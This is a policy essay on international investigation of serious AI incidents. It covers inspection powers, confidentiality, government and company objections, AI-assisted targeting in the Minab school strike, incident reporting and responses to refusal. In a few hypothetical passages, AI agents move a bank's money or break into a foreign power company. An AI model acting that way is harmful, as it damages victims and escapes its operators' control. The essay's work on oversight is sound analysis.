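At a minimum, international rules would set a common standard for national investigators. Each country that hosts a large developer or data center would have to give one independent agency the power to enter premises, preserve and copy records, interview staff and run the model under supervision. The standard should explicitly cover unreleased models. A preliminary report within 30 days looks feasible, since METR published four weeks after agreeing on its terms with OpenAI. Countries without a developer would need much less, mainly a contact office and people who can preserve a victim's server. Small states could share a team, as several West African countries do for air accidents.

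Staff interviews need the kind of protection that Annex 13 gives to pilots' statements. Transcripts need less protection because other developers could learn from them, so investigators should be free to publish relevant passages after removing customers' data and usable attack methods.

A country like Barbados would benefit most from the right to take part. Its investigator could work alongside the American investigators at OpenAI or Anthropic and attach a dissent to the final report. Barbados might not have anyone with the right training, so the international body should keep a list of experts whom a victim's country can appoint as its representatives, and should pay for them.

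ICAO is a weaker model for reviewing national reports. It collects them and audits whether countries have working investigation systems, but it does not routinely check an individual report's conclusions. The airlines' trade association also found that countries had published final reports on only a little over half of the accidents from 2018 to 2023. China issued statements on the first two anniversaries of the 2022 crash of a China Eastern airliner, but not on the third.

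An AI body should therefore review every report on a severe incident before the national team disbands. Reviewers would check whether the team had tested its records for completeness, whether the report explained the organizational causes as well as the technical ones, and whether it dealt with the other countries' comments. They could have sent Iran's report back on the second point. To do more than criticize the text, they would need to see the evidence behind it, including material the national agency left out of the public version.

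## Why might governments and companies refuse, and what could a body do then?

International reviewers can check a national report only if the agency that wrote it shows them its evidence. The agency needs to get that evidence from a company or an army, and any of the three may refuse. Some of their reasons for refusing are sound, and a body whose rules address those reasons should meet fewer refusals and recognize excuses more easily.

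### What companies fear

Developers would probably object first that an investigation could expose their trade secrets. A transcript can reveal how a company builds its agents, and training records reveal much more. But most questions about an incident don't require that much disclosure. To show that an agent moved a bank's money, for example, investigators need only the records of a single run. Questions about training do involve trade secrets, so investigators would have to read that material at the company and leave it there.

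Chemical companies once had the same worry. Before the Chemical Weapons Convention took effect, American manufacturers opened plants for trial inspections and helped negotiators write the confidentiality rules. Their trade association then urged the Senate to ratify the treaty. AI companies might also accept inspections more readily if they had tested the rules first. But they should not decide alone what counts as a secret. OpenAI and Anthropic both cut material from METR's reports, and readers cannot judge whether the companies cut too much.

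Theft of model weights is a more serious fear, but investigators who run the model on the developer's machines do not need a copy. Investigators could still remember a training method and take it to a competitor, so they should have to wait before working for another developer.

Concerns about legal liability are harder to address, because a company that expects lawsuits will want to tell an international body as little as possible. Besides protecting staff interviews, as aviation does, member states could bar courts from using any analysis a company volunteers. The protection should not cover logs, or a company could keep damaging records from its victims by handing the records to investigators. A bank that lost money, for example, should still be able to get the transcript through a court.

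### What governments fear

Governments have good historical reasons to suspect that inspectors may be spies. In the 1990s, a UN commission searched Iraq for banned weapons using inspectors lent by other governments. American newspapers revealed in January 1999 that American intelligence had used the commission's work to eavesdrop on Iraqi military communications. Iraq had complained about spying for years, while also obstructing the search. That December, the Security Council replaced the commission with one that employed its own inspectors. An AI body should employ its own inspectors from the start, because neither China nor the United States would be likely to let an engineer on the other government's payroll into its laboratories.

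A rival could also harm a company without entering its building, by tying up its security staff with a stream of letters about invented incidents. The body can limit this by sending all the letters itself, requiring some evidence from complainants, and turning away governments that repeatedly bring baseless complaints. The accused should also be able to contest a finding before other experts.

Better rules would not satisfy a government that objects to international authority itself. On September 23, 2026, the Security Council held its first meeting specifically about safety risks from increasingly capable AI. According to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026), White House science adviser Michael Kratsios warned there that international dialogue on AI "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance."

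A government may join a treaty and still reserve the right to refuse inspections. The United States joined the Chemical Weapons Convention, but its 1998 implementing law lets the president refuse any inspection that might threaten national security. The treaty contains no such exception. Congress could write the same clause into a law on AI, and the president could use it to shield a commercial developer from inspection if the military also uses its models.

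### The school in Minab

Military secrecy is the hardest reason to overcome. On February 28, 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli attack on Iran, a Tomahawk missile hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in the southern city of Minab. It killed more than 150 people, about 120 of them children, according to Global Issues' *UN fact-finding mission on Iran focuses on plight of civilians* (2026).

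The attackers used the Maven Smart System, software from the data company Palantir that combines intelligence and helps officers choose targets. O'Connor (2026) reported in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* that with its help they struck more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours and 13,000 in about a month. Former officials argued that such systems had largely worked as programmed, while the people using them may have been unable to keep up.

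It is still unclear what Maven did in this case. EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026) cites a Bloomberg report that the system recommended the school as a target. David Petraeus, a retired American general, believes a human made the final decision. Both accounts could be true, since an officer can approve a computer's suggestion without looking at it closely. Palantir maintains there is no evidence its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026).

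The American military has the records that could settle this. By March 11, its own investigators had provisionally concluded that the United States was responsible and had used outdated targeting data, according to a New York Times report cited in Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026). They also interviewed service members involved in the strike, but the Pentagon delayed a related intelligence review, according to a CNN report that appears in The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*. American lawmakers publicly demanded the findings on July 13 (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*). The Pentagon had not released them by November 26.

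The UN fact-finding mission on Iran, which the Human Rights Council created in 2022 after a crackdown on protests there, investigated the American strikes and included them in a report published on September 17. For the whole report, its experts interviewed 73 people and used satellite images, photographs and video. Iran left nearly three dozen requests unanswered, and the United States did not answer requests in June for information and meetings, according to The Korea Times' *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes* (2026).

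The experts concluded, without help from either government, that an American missile had hit the school and that the building was its intended point of impact. AsiaOne's *UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran* (2026) reports their explanation that American forces had intelligence placing a senior Iranian commander at the site and did not verify it adequately. The experts called this reckless and found reasonable grounds to believe it was a war crime.

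Their account differs from the leaked American one, since a false tip about a commander is not the same failure as an old record of a building's use. Both may have contributed, for example if an old record still listed the school as part of the Revolutionary Guard compound next door. The human rights lawyer Gabor Rona, in Lawfare's *Parsing the UN Fact-Finding Mission's Report on U.S. Strikes in Iran*, thought the experts could have said more to make a convincing case. American records of the decision would probably have helped them most.

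| Question about Minab | Evidence | Could an international body get it? |
|---|---|---|
| Whose missile hit the school? | Video, satellite images, missile fragments | Yes |
| How many people died? | Families, hospital and burial records | Partly; the Iranian authorities reported 168 deaths and the UN mission 157 |
| Was the school the intended target? | The pattern of damage | Probably |
| Did Maven recommend it? | American targeting logs | Only from leaks |
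| What did the approving officer see, and for how long? | American logs and testimony | Only from leaks |
| Did a language model summarize the intelligence, and correctly? | American logs | Only from leaks |

More legal powers over AI companies would not have changed the last three rows much. Maven reportedly ran Anthropic's Claude at the time. The Next Web's *Anthropic's CEO says he doesn't know if Claude was used* (2026) reported that Dario Amodei did not know what role, if any, Claude had in the strike. If so, inspectors at Anthropic's offices would have found little. If Iran had let inspectors visit Minab, they could have collected missile fragments and compiled a better list of the dead, but they would not have found targeting records there.

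A specialized AI body might not have been able to take the case. The criteria that Gomez and colleagues proposed allow military uses to be excluded, and the UN's scientific panel on AI has no mandate to cover them. The General Assembly has stressed that international law applies to military AI (Hickok, Rotenberg and colleagues, 2026, *A Defining Moment for the United Nations and the Future of AI*), but its resolutions don't give anyone the right to see a targeting log.

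A willing government could still answer a few narrow questions without exposing its sources, such as when anyone last checked what the building was used for, whether software proposed it as a target, and how long the human review took. The investigation of flight MH17 offers a precedent. American officials gave Dutch prosecutors a summary of secret intelligence about the missile launch, and Dutch officials with security clearance checked the material behind it. But the United States wanted that evidence to come out because it pointed to Russian-backed fighters, and it has much less reason to offer the same for Minab.

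For now, American institutions are more likely than an international body to uncover AI's role in the strike. Congress can subpoena the Pentagon, and officials sometimes disclose information when it suits them. In June the government revealed that it had used Grok, the AI model from Elon Musk's xAI, in strikes on Iran. It disclosed this to defend one of Musk's data centers in a lawsuit, according to *Trump Admin Admits to Using Grok to Bomb Iran In Federal Lawsuit* (Akram-Boshar, 2026).

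### Would strong powers discourage voluntary reports?

Companies and some safety researchers worry that an investigator with legal powers would make people write less down and report less. Wei and Heim's finding that teaching lessons and assigning blame require opposite designs supports this worry. But for fifty years, aviation has had both a strong investigator and extensive voluntary reporting.

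In 1975 the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) invited pilots to report their own mistakes and promised limited immunity, but pilots did not trust an agency that could take away their licenses. The next year NASA, which has no power over pilots, began collecting the reports instead. NASA removes names before anyone else sees the reports. The FAA waives the penalty for an unintentional violation if the pilot reported it within 10 days, unless it involved an accident or a crime. NASA now receives around 100,000 reports a year. Throughout this time the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) could subpoena airlines and investigate crashes, so its powers did not stop people from reporting.

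Protecting people who report mistakes can greatly increase the number of reports. In 2001 Denmark changed its law so that air traffic controllers and pilots could report mistakes confidentially without being punished. Danish air traffic control received 980 reports in the first year under the new law, up from about 15 the year before. Nearly all of the increase must have come from people's greater willingness to report, since mistakes had not risen 65-fold.

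Besides fear, incidents also go unreported because people don't realize they should report them. In 2012 the US health department's inspector general estimated that hospitals' internal reporting systems captured 14% of the events that harmed patients in a government insurance program. In most of the missed cases, staff had not thought they needed to report the event. OpenAI similarly said it had kept silent about the German wiki because it treated it as a matter for research publications. In cases like these, a clear list of what to report would help more than a promise of immunity.

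Companies can also abuse leniency. The FAA generally spares an airline a fine if it promptly discloses a violation and fixes it. In March 2007, Southwest Airlines disclosed that it had missed required checks for cracks on 46 planes, but kept flying them for days with an FAA supervisor's approval. Two FAA inspectors exposed this, and Southwest eventually paid $7.5 million. An AI developer should receive leniency only if it immediately stops the dangerous activity and warns victims.

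Confidentiality will be harder to provide in AI than in aviation. Thousands of pilots fly the same aircraft, so removing the name from a report usually hides who wrote it. Only a handful of companies could have a thousand AI agents attack another firm, so readers would guess which one filed the report. Protection from punishment therefore matters more than anonymity for AI reports, and engineers need it most, because they may fear their employer as much as any regulator.

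An international body should leave collecting near-miss reports to an organization that has no power to punish, and keep its own powers for serious incidents. It would probably still lose some voluntary help from companies that expect lawsuits. That loss seems acceptable because voluntary disclosure has been slow, as in the Medicare case.

### Fewer members, stronger inspections

A government that fears giving up too much can also choose an agreement with fewer members. A hackathon team that coded 128 arms control agreements found that those between two countries tended to have stronger inspections and heavier obligations than those with many members, which offered more consultation. Agreements with stronger inspection powers also tended to be more burdensome to comply with, but the right to contest a finding did not increase to the same degree.

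The coding recorded whether a clause existed, not whether anyone used it. New START, the last major nuclear treaty between the United States and Russia, allowed each side 18 inspections a year, but inspections stopped during the pandemic in 2020 and never resumed. The Chemical Weapons Convention is an exception to the general pattern, with 193 members and strong inspection rights on paper. The pattern still makes sense, because two rivals that inspect each other each get something in return. In a worldwide AI treaty, the few countries that host big developers would open their records to about 190 others that have almost nothing comparable to show them.

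An unequal treaty can also drive countries away. India rejected the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty as discriminatory because it left the five recognized nuclear powers with their weapons, and later built nuclear weapons of its own. If an AI treaty let the United States and China inspect others but exempted their own developers, other countries would have a similar complaint.

In September 2026 the United States announced a dialogue with China on AI and a channel for AI incidents. The Center on International Cooperation calls the arrangement narrow. Either country could use the channel to send a warning or ask a question, but the channel does not by itself entitle them to enter each other's laboratories or read each other's logs. So far the arrangement lacks the inspections that often come with a bilateral treaty.

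The channel could still be valuable in the first hours of an incident. If AI agents running in California broke into a Chinese power company, the Chinese government would need to know quickly whether the American government had ordered it. The American government could deny it, name the developer, and pass on the addresses to block. China might not believe the denial, but it would be more credible if these details matched China's own logs.

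A communication channel also helps only if both governments answer it. After an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, China's defense minister declined a call from his American counterpart. The two governments should therefore agree in advance on who answers, how fast, and which events require a message. American and Soviet leaders set up a hotline in 1963 and agreed in 1971 to notify each other of certain nuclear accidents, but they did not sign a treaty with extensive inspections on each other's territory until 1987. If a channel for AI incidents develops at that pace, it will be of little use in the next few years.

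A third country such as Barbados learns nothing through the channel unless one of the two governments chooses to share its information. The two governments could agree to copy an international body on any warning that affects other countries.

### After a refusal

The easiest response is to publish the refusal, with a list of the records the body asked for, the dates and the reason given. The WHO's experience suggests that publicity works when a government can end the criticism by making concessions it can accept. It did not work on the United States after Minab. The State Department answered that it had left the Human Rights Council and did "not give credibility to findings in this report," according to Gulf News' *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes*. A developer is more vulnerable to publicity than a superpower because customers such as banks and hospitals can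 choose another supplier.

The body could go further and draw an adverse inference, concluding that the missing evidence would have counted against whoever withheld it. International judges have been careful about this. After mines damaged two British warships in Albanian waters in 1946, the International Court of Justice ruled that Albania must have known about the minefield. It reasoned that a victim who cannot reach evidence on another state's territory may rely more on circumstantial evidence. But when Britain withheld its own naval orders in the same case, citing secrecy, the court drew no conclusion from the refusal.

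An AI body should be equally careful about what it infers from missing records. Suppose a developer is ordered to preserve its logs but loses those covering one night, and a bank's records show the developer's servers connecting that night. The body could reasonably find that the developer's agent made the transfers, but not that its managers knew. The inference is fair only if an innocent party would probably have produced the records. At Minab, a refusal to produce logs would prove little about Maven, because the Pentagon would probably keep its targeting logs secret whatever they contained.

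Evidence from third parties is usually more persuasive than an inference. Victims can supply their own logs, and a cloud provider's billing records can show when a developer's machines were running and how heavily they were used. Foreign investigators may not be able to get those records directly. Since 2024, an agreement with the United States has allowed Australian police to order data from American internet companies in serious criminal cases. Police cannot use the agreement to target American companies, so it would probably not give them access to OpenAI's own files.

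Whistleblowers can explain decisions that aren't recorded in any log, but they take considerable personal risk. In Iran, a bill would punish people for contact with the UN mission, according to the Center for Human Rights in Iran's *UN Fact-Finding Mission Urges Iran to Withdraw Bill Criminalizing Contact*. An American soldier who gave classified targeting records to a foreign investigator could go to prison. California's AI safety law protects certain employees who take concerns to the state attorney general, federal authorities or their own managers, but not those who take them to an international body. Member states would have to add the body to such laws, or it would be asking engineers to risk their careers without protection.

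Making market access conditional on cooperation puts more pressure on a company or its home government. The chemical weapons treaty restricts trade in some chemicals with countries that stay out. American manufacturers estimated that they could lose up to $600 million a year in sales if the United States did not join, which helps explain why they lobbied for ratification. In aviation, the FAA rates other countries' safety oversight, and airlines from a country that fails cannot add flights to the United States. The FAA downgraded India in January 2014 and restored its rating 15 months later, after India had hired more inspectors and fixed other problems.

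Both measures worked because the market was large and the condition was clear. Barbados alone could not do this to OpenAI, but the European Union could, and so could a group of smaller countries acting together. Cutting off a model overnight would hurt their own businesses, so they might begin by denying government contracts to a company that refuses.

Conditions on access to AI chips would be powerful against some countries and nearly useless against others. In *Iran and the opportunities and limits of an “IAEA for AI”*, Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, says he thinks the chip supply chain is easier to monitor than nuclear weapons programs because there is only one TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most advanced chips, and one ASML, the Dutch company that makes the machines for producing them. But the United States, which designs most of the leading chips and controls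 their export, could threaten other countries' supplies and would be very unlikely to cut off its own developers. China has been building its own chips for years, partly to escape such pressure.

Even a widely believed finding may not settle a dispute. Brundage, who supports an "IAEA for AI", wrote during the 2025 strikes on Iran that almost nobody doubted the nuclear agency's main conclusions, yet bombs were falling anyway. The agency's Board had found Iran in breach, but this did not prevent the war. The finding probably did not cause the war either, because Israel had evidently prepared its attack long before.

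Brundage also describes a "last mile" problem. Inspectors could measure how much uranium Iran had enriched, but the United States and Israel apparently still disagreed about whether Iran had decided to build a weapon. Similarly, after an attack by an AI agent, investigators might prove which company's model carried it out but not whether a government had wanted it.
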